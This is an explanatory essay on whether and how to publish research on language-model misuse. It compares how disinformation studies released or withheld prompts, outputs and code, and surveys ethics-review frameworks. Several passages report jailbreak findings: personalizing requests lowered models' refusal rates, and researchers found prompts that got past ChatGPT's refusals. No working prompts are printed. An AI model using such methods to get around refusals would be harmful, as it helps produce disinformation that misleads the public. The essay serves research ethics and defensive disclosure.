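# Publishing research on language-model misuse: ethical review, withheld prompts and restricted datasets

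## What a misuse study produces and why publishing it is a dilemma

A misuse study shows, under controlled conditions, that a language model can serve a harmful purpose such as writing disinformation. The researchers get a model to produce the harmful text, measure the output and write a paper. They must then decide what to do with the other material they produced, because material that proves a weakness can also help someone exploit it. One option is to share the generated texts only with approved people, on strict terms, and withhold the instructions that produced them.

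A language model is a program that continues text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained an early model, GPT-2, on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, given all the words before it. Developers also trained later models to follow instructions and turn down some requests. A person gives the model text, called the prompt, and the model responds with text called the output. A refusal is an output in which the model declines to provide what the prompt asked for.

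Suppose a team wants to know whether models will write fake news on request. The team invents a silly claim, that carrots dug up on a Tuesday glow in the dark, and writes three prompts asking for a news article that supports it. One is a plain request, one asks for an article aimed at keen gardeners, and one asks for the style of a village newspaper. The team sends each prompt to four models, ten times per model because the same prompt can produce a different text each time, and collects 120 outputs. Two readers mark which outputs are refusals and how convincing the rest are. They find 30 refusals and 90 articles supporting the claim.

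Real studies use claims that can hurt people. In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) had six models write articles on false stories, including some about vaccines and the war in Ukraine. They offered the texts on request but withheld the prompts.

### What is left to publish or withhold

The paper contains the finding and usually a general description of the method. Anything else the study produces is an artefact, and each artefact has its own possible users.

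| What the study produces | Who could use it well | Who could use it for harm |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Developers, who learn that their refusals fail | A misuser, who learns which model is worth trying |
| General description of the method | Researchers judging whether the test was fair | A patient misuser looking for a starting point |
| Exact prompts | Developers training models to refuse them; researchers testing newer models | A misuser who copies them and skips the trial and error |
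| Generation code, which sends the prompts and saves the outputs | Researchers rerunning the experiment | A misuser who swaps in other claims and makes articles in bulk |
| Outputs | People building detectors of machine-written text, who need specimens | A propagandist who posts them as they stand |
| Annotations, the readers' judgements of each output | Researchers checking the ratings | A misuser picking out the most convincing texts |
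| Analysis code, which turns outputs and annotations into results | Researchers looking for mistakes in the counts | Almost nobody, though it could help a misuser score new texts |

A study's outputs are a fixed set, such as 90 articles about carrots, whereas its prompts and generation code can be used to produce more articles on any subject. This is the main reason for treating prompts and code differently from outputs, although a misuser who can write a good prompt unaided gains little from someone else's.

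Knowledge or tools that serve both protective and harmful ends are called dual use, a term first used outside computing. European Union export rules apply it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2014) applied it to legitimate research whose results could also be deliberately used for harm. (US rules for risky biology have since changed. CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, describes a July 2026 policy that replaced several earlier ones.) In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) found the military definition too narrow for language technology and proposed one based on intent. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of something its makers developed without harmful intent. Their definition excludes unintended harms, such as a translation system reproducing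 gender stereotypes.

A misuse study is still an awkward case. Most dual-use tools do something useful that a bad actor can use for another purpose, but the carrot prompts serve only to obtain fake news. Their only protective value is in showing that they work.

Researchers have not always given such questions much time. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people working in language technology in the spring of 2022. Of those who completed the survey, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, they most often answered that they did nothing (31.8%). Only 48 of 256 participants finished, so the figures are rough, and people who finish a survey on dual use probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

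### Replication and reanalysis

Other scientists can check a result in two ways, and withholding prompts affects them very differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability as getting consistent results from newly collected data. The data in a misuse study are the model's outputs, so reproducing a result means measuring the original outputs again, while replicating it means generating new ones with the same method.

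A reanalysis of the carrot study would recount the refusals in the 120 saved outputs. It might show that the readers had missed ten polite refusals, or that the analysis code counted one model twice. But if the team had generated 200 outputs and thrown away the dull ones, finding that out would require a replication, which means sending the same prompts to the same models and checking whether about three in four outputs again support the claim.

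Reanalysis requires the outputs, and preferably the annotations and analysis code. Replication requires the prompts, the generation settings and models that are still available. A team that shares its outputs and withholds its prompts therefore allows reanalysis but mostly prevents replication. An outsider can still write new prompts from the general description, but if the results differ, nobody can tell whether the original study was wrong or the new prompts were worse.

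### Two claims that can both be true

Publishing a misuse study helps people who defend against misuse. Developers can see where refusals fail, detector builders get examples to train on, and other researchers can find errors in the study or track whether newer models do better. Publishing also helps misusers by saving them effort or giving them finished text. The same working prompt helps both groups, since it is evidence that a refusal fails and also shows how to get past it.

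OpenAI faced a small version of this dilemma in 2019, when it built a detector for text written by GPT-2. The detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI thought was too low to rely on alone. The company published it anyway to support research on detection, and acknowledged that anyone with a copy could use it to practise evading detection.

The balance between the two effects is an empirical matter and may differ between fields. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) suggests that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. Crootof (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that researchers can always release withheld work later, whereas publication cannot be undone. That favours holding back, but Crootof also warns that a strict rule of caution would paralyse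 useful work, because some harm is always imaginable.

An organisation can overstate a danger to justify keeping something secret for selfish reasons. Crootof calls this the pretext problem. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts dual-use results as a legitimate reason for AI companies to leave safety research unpublished, but reports anecdotal evidence that worries about public relations also influence the decision. Outsiders who see only that something is missing can't easily tell which reason applies. Crootof proposes that researchers publish their reasons for withholding, so that others can criticise weak ones.

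### From software flaws to GPT-2

AI researchers adopted the practice of withholding part of a result largely from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maintainer before telling the public, which is called coordinated disclosure. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, notes that this fits AI research badly because it is often unclear whom to tell. For example, a new technique for making realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no maintainer to notify. Disclosure is somewhat easier for a misuse study because the tested model has a developer.

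The test case was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, with a technical paper and the code for generating text, citing fears that the technology could be used to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model, and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. In May it moved to what it called staged release, publishing progressively larger models over time so that people could study the effects at each step. It made the 345-million-parameter version public and gave the two larger ones to selected partners.

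In May, OpenAI also published a dataset of outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2, with roughly 250,000 samples for each model and setting. The two largest models were still closed to the public, so the dataset let researchers studying misuse examine their outputs without access to the models themselves.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 divided opinion at once. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release, arguing that this side had received little thoughtful attention. Crootof reports that other critics accused OpenAI of scaremongering for publicity and proposed renaming it "ClosedAI". Still, some developers followed OpenAI's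 example. The makers of Grover, a similar model, held back their largest version, and Connor Leahy, an independent programmer who had rebuilt the full GPT-2, decided not to publish his copy.

Leahy was not the only one to replicate the model. According to the newsletter item *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model while it was still withheld, and two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling did so in August. Withholding the model had delayed its replication by some months.

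OpenAI released the full model about nine months after the first announcement. Its decision rested partly on a comparison with what was already public. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the largest version seemed to add little. An artefact's marginal misuse value is what it adds to what a misuser already has or could easily get. Other partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. That lack of evidence doesn't show whether the alarm was empty, as critics could claim, or caution had worked, as supporters could claim, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

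### Publication norms, then and now

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) tried to draw general practices from the episode. Its consultations found no consensus. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their concern, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. The white paper made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences, and make discussing those consequences normal. Research leaders should review consequences earlier and commend people who point out bad ones. Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish. The white paper also encouraged researchers to concentrate on the capability their own work adds, because repeating the general dangers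 of a technology gives readers little new information.

Partnership on AI's guidance on release strategies is more practical for a team that already has a set of prompts. It treats openness as a spectrum and names four things a researcher can vary: when to release, to whom, which components, and under what terms of use. A team that shares a misuse study's texts with approved researchers under a contract, but withholds the prompts, is using the last three. Partnership on AI acknowledges that such measures make misuse harder and delay it but don't guarantee safety, that vetting people is difficult, and that terms of use may not deter anyone willing to break them. Withholding key parts of the work also prevents other researchers from reproducing it.

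GPT-2 is no longer a serious threat, but the argument about releasing it has returned with much stronger models. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos to the public, citing its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. No major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. There was more evidence of danger than there had been with GPT-2. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, though against weak defences, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* cites thousands of flaws the model had found in operating systems and browsers.

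Restricting access has since become more common. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a note on a TIME article, describes how leading companies increasingly limit access to their most capable models. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies worry about models too powerful ever to release. Opposition to restriction has also sharpened. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that it concentrates power in a few companies and draws money away from strengthening defences. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) seeks a middle course for models that anyone can download, in which a risk assessment determines how open each model should be.

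These disputes concern whole models, which are very expensive to build, whereas a prompt may be only a paragraph long and a reader can memorise it. Researchers who test models for misuse have still arrived at a similar compromise. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) publish their methods and aggregate results, withhold the exact prompts and code, and let only authorised reviewers see the underlying evidence.

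## What researchers have released and what they have withheld

Zugecova and colleagues, at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava, shared their disinformation articles but not their prompts, and explained in an appendix how they reached that decision. They first posted the paper in December 2024 and presented it in July 2025 at ACL, a major conference on language technology. Other researchers studying the same problem, some of them at the same institute, have made very different choices about what to release.

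### The personalized disinformation study

Earlier research had shown that language models would write false news articles and could tailor advertisements or political messages to particular readers. Zugecova and colleagues wanted to know what happens when someone asks a model to do both at once. They define personalized disinformation as disinformation that appeals to the concerns and emotions of a specific group.

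The researchers chose six false stories that professional fact-checkers had already documented. Three concern health, such as the claim that planes spray the public with chemicals, and three concern politics, such as the claim that Ukraine hosts secret American biological laboratories. The team paired each story with seven target groups: students, parents, seniors, rural residents, urban residents, European conservatives and European liberals. It then asked for articles at three levels of personalization. The request mentioned no group at the lowest level, named one at the middle level, and both named and described one at the highest.

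Six models wrote the articles: OpenAI's GPT-4o and five that anyone can download (Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo, and the older Falcon and Vicuna). The team collected three texts for each combination of six models, six stories, seven groups and three levels, for a total of 2,268 articles. It named the dataset PerDisNews.

Most of the models complied. The team counted refusals in two ways, by searching for stock phrases and by asking a language model whether each text contained a refusal. The two methods agreed on 97% of the texts. By the second method, Gemma refused 66% of requests, Falcon 7% (16% by the phrase search), Llama 5%, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo about 1%, and Vicuna almost none. Excluding refusals, only 20 texts in the whole dataset argued against the false story.

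Refusals became less common as the requests became more personalized. Zugecova and colleagues report rates of 5.2% with no group, 4.5% with a named group and 3.5% with a described group. These figures add up to the overall refusal rate of about 13%, so they are probably shares of the whole dataset. Each level of personalization supplied a third of the texts, so the rates within the levels would be about 15.6%, 13.5% and 10.5%.

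The team concludes that personalization effectively works as a jailbreak, a way around a model's refusals. The evidence is weaker than that term suggests. Gemma accounted for roughly five in six refusals, so the drop in refusals depends largely on one model. The team reports the same tendency for every model, but Vicuna almost never refused, so its refusal rate had little room to fall. The team also concedes that another feature of the requests, such as their length, might explain the difference.

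Most of the articles suited their intended readers. Three language models scored each text from 0 (not personalized at all) to 3 (well personalized), and five of the authors scored a sample of 109. The average human and model scores correlated strongly (0.76), but after rounding they matched exactly in only 56% of cases. They agreed on whether a text was personalized at all in 92% of cases. The three scoring models had also written half of the articles, and language models tend to give their own work higher scores, so the team averaged the three models' scores to reduce this bias. Every model except Falcon produced mostly well-personalized text when it didn't refuse. Articles for European conservatives scored highest, and those for students and urban residents scored lowest.

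Personalized articles were also slightly harder to recognise as machine-written. On average, three detection programs identified 90.9% of the texts written for no particular group and 87.7% of those written for a described group. The best of the three identified 99.6% at every level of personalization.

Zugecova and colleagues tested what models will write, but not whether the articles persuaded the people they targeted. They also cite researchers who argue that generative AI does little to solve a propagandist's main problem, reaching an audience, and that closely targeted messages persuade only slightly better than ordinary ones. The team therefore had to decide what to release when nobody had measured the size of the possible harm.

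### How the team chose between prompts and outputs

The authors assessed the risks with the institute's own experts on AI ethics and law. They considered legal risks, meaning threats to fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and risks to the people most affected, including social media users, other researchers and the authors themselves. Four risks seemed most severe: third-party misuse, misinterpretation of the research, damage to national security, and manipulation of what the public believes. The national security concern was mainly that a foreign government might sponsor a disinformation campaign, for instance to convince voters that an election was unfair.

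The researchers considered two kinds of third-party misuse, meaning harm that outsiders do with a study's results. Someone might use the results to rank models by how well they write personalized disinformation, or might use the prompting method themselves. Withholding the prompts does not prevent the ranking, because the paper reports that Gemma usually refuses such requests and Vicuna almost never does, and the team could have prevented it only by leaving out this main finding.

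To address misuse of the prompting method, the researchers considered sharing either the dataset without the method or the method without the dataset. They judged sharing the method more dangerous because people with bad intentions could study it to learn what models can do and become more skilled at using them. Such people could also apply the most effective prompts, with hardly any effort, to other false stories about health or politics.

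The authors recognised that withholding the prompts would make the study harder for other researchers to replicate, and they accepted this limitation. They also reserved the right to limit the dataset to non-commercial research and to forbid recipients from passing it on. They said they wanted to prevent excessive data mining and stop people from combining the texts with unsuitable data. Whether such restrictions are legally enforceable is a separate question.

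The reasoning is sensible, but it covers only two of the available options. The team could have published both prompts and outputs, as colleagues at the institute had done a year earlier. It could also have given approved researchers the prompts on the same terms as the texts, which would have let some outsiders repeat the experiment. The appendix doesn't discuss either option or estimate how much a misuser would gain from the prompts or from the texts. The team gives good reasons to think the prompts are riskier than the texts, but that alone doesn't show that publishing the prompts would be dangerous.

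The paper includes a general account of the method, the titles of the six stories, full descriptions of the seven groups, the scoring guidelines and a few short excerpts from the articles. The team withholds the specific prompts and the generation code.

The authors also took several other precautions to protect people whom the study might hurt directly. They chose broad target groups and avoided religious groups and marginalised minorities, because detailed findings about a small group can harm its members even when no individual is identifiable. However, in a side experiment they tried five narrower profiles, including a rural pensioner interested in gardening and healing herbs, and found the tailoring slightly better. They searched the articles for personal information and anonymised what they found. They also planned to include a contact address in the dataset so that people who felt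 affected could complain.

Because reading disinformation about war and disease for days is unpleasant, the team gave the scorers well-being guidelines and daily routines with breaks, and left most of the scoring to language models. The team considered asking members of the target groups to rate the articles written for them, which would have shown more about the articles' effect, but rejected the idea on ethical grounds.

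The authors feared that some readers would treat the paper as a manual, and that others would think it promoted a political opinion because the stories touch on the war in Ukraine and COVID-19. To prevent these misreadings, they planned plain-language articles, blogs and podcasts explaining that they were testing models for weaknesses.

Zugecova and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they publish the generated texts. In a more precise footnote on the first page, they explain that they supply the dataset on request, for non-commercial research and under strict conditions. Anyone who asks for the texts may therefore be refused or receive no reply. According to the same footnote, the analysis code is in an online repository, and the generation code is withheld with the approval of the institute's ethics board.

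### Before and after at the same institute

Another team at the Kempelen Institute printed its prompts in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023) and put its code and all 1,200 generated articles online. Three of the six authors, Dominik Macko, Robert Moro and Ivan Srba, later worked on the personalized disinformation study.

In 2023, Vykopal and colleagues considered the objection that their work might help bad actors. They cited the security engineering motto that "security through obscurity is not security", meaning that a system isn't safe merely because its weaknesses are secret. They also argued that experts and the public have a right to know what the technology can do, and that the paper helps bad actors only marginally because they can easily try the models themselves. Anyone could generate the same number of articles with ChatGPT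 for roughly $10, they noted. From these arguments, they concluded that withholding the data would not be an effective way to reduce the risk.

Zugecova and colleagues don't answer these arguments in their appendix, although three of them co-wrote the earlier paper. Their new study concerned personalization, which seemed to make refusals less likely. An ethics board also reviewed the new study, while the earlier paper's ethics section mentions no such review. Either difference could explain the reversal, but the researchers don't say which did, or whether they simply changed their minds.

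The later study also shows how useful the open release was. Zugecova and colleagues took their six stories from the 20 in the earlier study, and used its 1,200 machine-written articles, along with 73 written by people, to choose and calibrate their detection programs. They also used its human ratings to check whether a language model could reliably recognise refusals and tell whether a text supported a false story. As members of the same institute, they could probably have obtained all this anyway, but the open release meant that a team elsewhere could have done the same work without asking anyone for the data.

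The institute kept the stricter approach in its next study. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) extended the experiment to 10 languages and 16 downloadable models, producing 17,280 texts. Half of the requests were for texts arguing against the false stories, partly to balance the harmful half with a useful one. In a footnote, Macko promises to release the analysis code, and the dataset on request, for non-commercial research under strict conditions, but does not mention the prompts or the generation code. Despite the restricted release, the paper was published in a 2026 conference volume, according to KInIT's own *Publications* page.

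### Decisions elsewhere

Two other teams released their prompts and outputs in 2023. One of them, Pan and colleagues (2023), studied what happens when fabricated documents get into the collections that question-answering systems search, in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. They published the documents and the prompts that produced them, though they acknowledged that people might misuse both. One reason was that anyone could repeat the process through OpenAI's public service, even without the team's code. They also cited the makers of Grover, the fake-news model from 2019, who had argued that defending against a threat requires a realistic simulation of it.

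Pan and colleagues also had a scientific reason for releasing all their prompts and documents. The OpenAI model they used does not reliably give the same output twice, so nobody could reproduce the documents exactly, and the release was meant to make up for this as far as possible.

Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, released their code, prompts and synthetic texts so that others could reproduce and extend the work. They acknowledged the risk of misuse and advised users to act responsibly, but nothing enforces that advice. They withheld the original misinformation that people had written and circulated, because they thought releasing only synthetic variations would minimise harmful uses. Teams that restrict machine-written texts make nearly the opposite judgement, although human-written falsehoods are often still available where people first posted them.

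For *Lying Blindly*, Heppell, Bakir and Bontcheva (2024) used ChatGPT to produce short false claims about the war in Ukraine. They published summary statistics and a general description of their method, but put the exact prompts and full datasets in a restricted repository on Zenodo, a data-sharing site, where researchers can request access. An approved researcher can therefore replicate the study with the original prompts, which is not possible for PerDisNews because the Kempelen appendix offers no such access.

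The team gave separate reasons for restricting the prompts and the texts. The prompt still worked quite well when the team retried it on newer versions of ChatGPT, and users could easily change the topic and did not have to supply a false story. The team thought its general description would let a knowledgeable researcher understand the method without giving others something to copy. Heppell and colleagues restricted the texts because they worried that a public collection of false claims would help people produce longer disinformation. Aside from the risk of misuse, they could not guarantee that ChatGPT had not reproduced copyrighted work.

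Bugaud (2026) made the strictest decision, and one of the newest, in *Unpredictable Safety*. The paper tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on requests for help with harmful acts in seven areas, including human trafficking, corruption and surveillance. Bugaud withholds the prompts, the models' responses and the scores attached to them because, in Bugaud's view, releasing them would amount to publishing a tested catalogue of jailbreaks. Qualified safety researchers may request aggregate results, but not the prompts or responses.

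Bugaud withholds the material but describes the method in enough detail for others to rebuild the experiment, including the model versions and scoring rules. The offer of aggregate results adds little, since the paper already gives compliance rates for each area and model. Withholding the prompts also limits safety work, because Bugaud suggests using them to train models to refuse harmful requests more consistently, and nobody else can try this for now.

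The table compares what each team made available. "Not specified" means that the team's statement about release does not cover the item.

| Study | Prompts | Outputs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues, 2023 | Public | Public | Public |
| Pan and colleagues, 2023 | Public | Public | Public |
| Lucas and colleagues, 2023 | Public | Public, without the original human-written misinformation | Public |
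| Heppell and colleagues, 2024 | On request, for research | On request, for research | Not specified |
| Zugecova and colleagues, 2024 | Withheld | On request, for non-commercial research | Analysis code public, generation code withheld |
| Macko, 2026 | Not specified | Promised on request, for non-commercial research | Analysis code promised, generation code not specified |
| Bugaud, 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Not specified |

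### What the differences depend on

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions about the risk. Vykopal et al. and Pan et al. concluded that their material added little to what a misuser could already do, while Zugecova et al. and Heppell et al. considered reuse and concluded that a misuser could very easily reuse a working prompt.

Both releasing and withholding prompts can be justified, depending on how the model responds to plain requests. A working prompt saves a misuser some trial and error if the model refuses all such requests, but there is no reason to withhold it if the model writes disinformation for anyone who asks. ChatGPT's website refused every plain request for disinformation from Heppell's team but always complied with the team's own prompt, so the case for withholding that prompt was fairly strong. Vykopal's team published prompts that were ordinary requests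 for a news article, and most of the models accepted them.

The personalized disinformation study falls between the two. Most of the models it tested hardly ever refused, so a misuser would need no special prompt for them. Gemma is the main exception, but a misuser can learn from the abstract, without seeing any prompts, that personalization makes refusals less likely. Having the missing prompts would mainly save the misuser time, and a research team can try to estimate how much.

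Researchers don't always withhold prompts that get around refusals. Lucas and colleagues worked with GPT-3.5, the model behind the version of ChatGPT that Heppell's team tested. It refused their plain requests, and like Heppell's team, they found a way around the refusals. Heppell's team did not publish its prompts, but Lucas and colleagues put more weight on letting everyone reproduce the work and published theirs.

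The outputs also differ in what a misuser could do with them. A finished article on one false story is useful mainly to someone who wants to spread that story. The claims in the ChatGPT study are only about twenty words long, and someone could prompt a model to expand each one into a full article. Bugaud's responses include practical guidance on committing harmful acts, which could be dangerous even if only one person read it. Sharing the outputs and withholding the prompts makes sense for news articles, but it would make little sense for instructions, because the outputs themselves could be dangerous.

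The size of a dataset may also affect whether researchers restrict it. For *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation, and Disinformation*, Leite and colleagues (2025) built a collection of almost 1.6 million texts, about 700 times as many as PerDisNews. They grant access on request to researchers working on model safety, transparency and responsible AI development. A misuser could easily replace ten dollars' worth of articles, but reproducing 1.6 million texts would take more money and time.

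Few of the reasons teams give for their decisions rest on measurement. Vykopal and colleagues calculated what it would cost to generate their texts again, and Heppell and colleagues tried their prompt on newer versions of the model. These checks are modest, but they help outsiders judge the decisions. A low price is a reason not to worry about releasing the texts, but it has little bearing on whether to release a prompt that defeats refusals. A prompt that still works today may fail after the next update, which would weaken the reason for withholding it. None of the teams that restrict their prompts has announced a date for reconsidering.

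Formal review does not explain the pattern either. Heppell's and Zugecova's teams both restricted their material and report approval from an ethics board or similar institutional review. But Bugaud, who withheld the most, mentions no such review in the paper's ethics statement. A team could also decide on restrictions first and then take them to a board for approval.

The three fully open releases in the table date from 2023, and the restricted ones came later. That might reflect stronger models or growing caution, but seven papers are too few to establish a trend. Heppell's team also cited an earlier precedent for restricting data, a 2023 benchmark for detecting machine-written text. Its lead author, Macko, and two of its other authors, Moro and Srba, also worked on a fully open dataset that year.

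Researchers have nevertheless begun to describe release on request as best practice. Macko uses the phrase and cites as precedents the personalized disinformation study, which Macko co-wrote, and the study by Leite and colleagues. Leite's team also uses the phrase and cites Macko's 2023 benchmark as one of its precedents. Kalina Bontcheva is an author of both the Leite study and the ChatGPT study, and the European project vera.ai supported both the ChatGPT study and the personalized disinformation study. These researchers may well be right, but their citations mostly show that a small group of colleagues agrees. Vykopal's study also had vera.ai funding, but neither Macko nor Leite's team lists its open release as a precedent.

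## Getting third-party misuse considered by an ethics board

The Kempelen Institute's ethics board approved its researchers' decision to withhold the generation code for the personalized disinformation study. A team elsewhere could be told that a similar study doesn't need ethical review. The United States set up its review boards after doctors abused patients in medical experiments, and the boards' main job is still to protect people who take part in research. The people most at risk from a misuse study may not have taken part in it, such as readers who believe a false article.

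### What American boards review

American ethics boards, known as institutional review boards (IRBs), follow the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. The rule covers research on human subjects that those agencies conduct, fund or regulate, and universities generally require board approval for other human-subjects research too. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information through contact or intervention, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. A team that sends prompts to a language model and counts the refusals normally does neither.

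Other parts of a misuse study may involve human subjects. Showing volunteers false articles and measuring whether they believe them clearly involves human subjects. Paying two people to rate articles is less clear, because the team is studying the articles, not the raters. A model might also reproduce someone's private details. A board that gets involved for one of these reasons will look at consent or privacy and may never ask what happens to the prompts.

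Even when a board reviews a study, the Common Rule limits which risks the board weighs. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the board must find the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among those risks. The regulation's example is an effect on public policy, so the clause is presumably meant to keep boards from blocking studies because members dislike the findings' possible effects.

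The provision concerns risks to subjects, and the victims of third-party misuse usually aren't subjects, so it wouldn't help a researcher much to argue that somebody copying a prompt the day after publication is not a long-range effect. A board may therefore weigh the value of the knowledge when it assesses a study, but not the harm that a stranger could do with it.

Institutions can fill this gap. Under section 46.112, a university's officials may review and reject a study that the board has approved, although they can't approve one without the board. A university could therefore ask a separate committee to consider misuse. HHS has shown some interest in third-party research risks, and its *Revised Common Rule Resources* page lists a 2021 workshop on them.

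In *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013) suggest that the riskiest computing research might eventually need something like the biosafety committees that oversee American research on viruses and other hazards. They write that these committees include more specialists than ordinary ethics boards, review the work more often and examine the lead researcher's expertise more closely. The lead researcher and a member of the laboratory's technical staff also take part.

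### What the European Union asks applicants

Researchers who apply for European Union funding have to think about misuse. They fill in a table of ethics issues and, if any apply, write a self-assessment. Two questions in the misuse section of the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) fit a misuse study well. The first is whether the methods or knowledge could harm people if someone modified or enhanced them. The second is whether they could serve purposes other than the intended ones, and whether that would be unethical.

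Applicants whose work raises such concerns must assess the risk and explain how they will prevent misuse. The Commission suggests measures such as publishing only part of the results, using dummy data and appointing an independent ethics advisor. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, must also consider whether an AI system or technique could harm democracy, the media or other parts of society. They must consider "plausible alternative uses" as well as intended ones.

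The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) includes a blunt question about a project's materials and knowledge: "What would happen if they ended up in the wrong hands?" One of its examples is a team that looks for weaknesses in airport security. The findings could help airports fix the weaknesses, or help someone plan an attack on the airports studied. Research on language-model misuse poses the same problem.

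Applicants use a separate security table to report knowledge that someone could adapt for crime or terrorism, and the ethics table to report other kinds of misuse. A disinformation study could belong in either, since some false articles are legal and others are part of a fraud. A team that isn't sure would do well to raise the issue in both.

The applicant's self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, and the Commission may later check whether the researchers have kept to it. If they haven't, it can reduce or end the grant. The European Research Council's *Ethics guidance* describes an extensive assessment, before anyone signs the grant, for a minority of projects with serious or complex issues. The council may also ask the researchers to appoint an ethics advisor or board.

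The European procedure has its own weaknesses. It applies only to applicants for EU funding, who assess themselves before they have written any prompts. An applicant can therefore promise to withhold dangerous prompts without knowing whether the study will produce any.

### What approval shows

Under the Common Rule, approval means that a board has reviewed the research and that the institution may conduct it within certain limits. When an American team reports approval, readers can tell that somebody checked the protection of its human subjects, but not whether anyone considered how the prompts could be misused. A finding of "no human subjects" is even less informative about misuse, because it means only that the study falls outside the board's remit.

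*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025) describes a case that made security researchers more wary of relying on ethics boards. A team tested whether it could introduce vulnerabilities into open-source software by experimenting on Linux without its developers' consent. The team did not consult its board until peer reviewers advised it to, and the board then decided that the study did not involve human subjects. A leading conference accepted the paper, but the team withdrew it after wide criticism.

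The Linux developers were directly involved in the experiment, whether or not the board recognised them as subjects, but someone who later reads a false article is much further from what a board normally examines. Approval can still be good evidence that researchers considered misuse if the board looked at their release plan, as the Kempelen board seems to have done for the generation code, so readers need to know what the board reviewed.

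### The Menlo Report's four principles

Computer security researchers have a framework that covers people outside the study. *The Menlo Report* (2012), by David Dittrich, Erin Kenneally and colleagues, adapts the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the Common Rule, to research on computers and networks. It keeps Belmont's three principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

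| Principle | What it asks of researchers | What a misuse study might do |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Obtain informed consent from subjects, and consider other people whom the research affects | Warn raters about the texts and let them stop; protect people whom the outputs name |
| Beneficence | Assess harms and benefits systematically, then reduce the likely harms and increase the likely benefits | Compare what each release option would give defenders and misusers |
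| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly, and don't target people arbitrarily | Check whether the chosen false stories expose an already mistreated group to more abuse |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and take responsibility | State what the team is withholding, why, and who decided |

The authors argue that researchers should ask whether their work could harm people, not just whether it has human subjects. This broader question covers third-party misuse. The authors list malicious actors among the stakeholders because criminals also read published research. They also say that researchers must identify plausible risks themselves rather than leave this to an ethics board.

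Beneficence doesn't require a team to eliminate every possible harm. The authors warn that trying to avert all risk would discourage useful research, while ignoring risk could hurt people. This leaves much to judgement. For example, beneficence may favour withholding a prompt, while openness about methods favours publishing it.

The US Department of Homeland Security, which funded the report, has since archived it without offering a replacement, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues. Researchers still use it, and four of six major security conferences refer to it directly or indirectly in their 2026 ethics rules.

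### A stakeholder analysis, step by step

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the research or whom the research can affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 types. Some are direct stakeholders, such as study participants and the researchers, and others are indirect, such as users of an affected system, the wider public and adversaries who might misuse the results. The boundary is loose, and one of the guide's worked examples counts adversaries as direct stakeholders because attackers could pick up the team's testing tool and use it.

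Their guide deals with identifying stakeholders and leaves the later steps to others. Combined with *The Menlo Report*, it gives a procedure like this:

1. List everyone whom running the study might affect, then everyone whom publishing it might affect. The lists will differ.
2. Write down what each group could gain and how the study could harm it.
3. Choose a way to reduce each harm, and check whether doing so creates a problem for someone else.
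4. Write down the harm that would remain.
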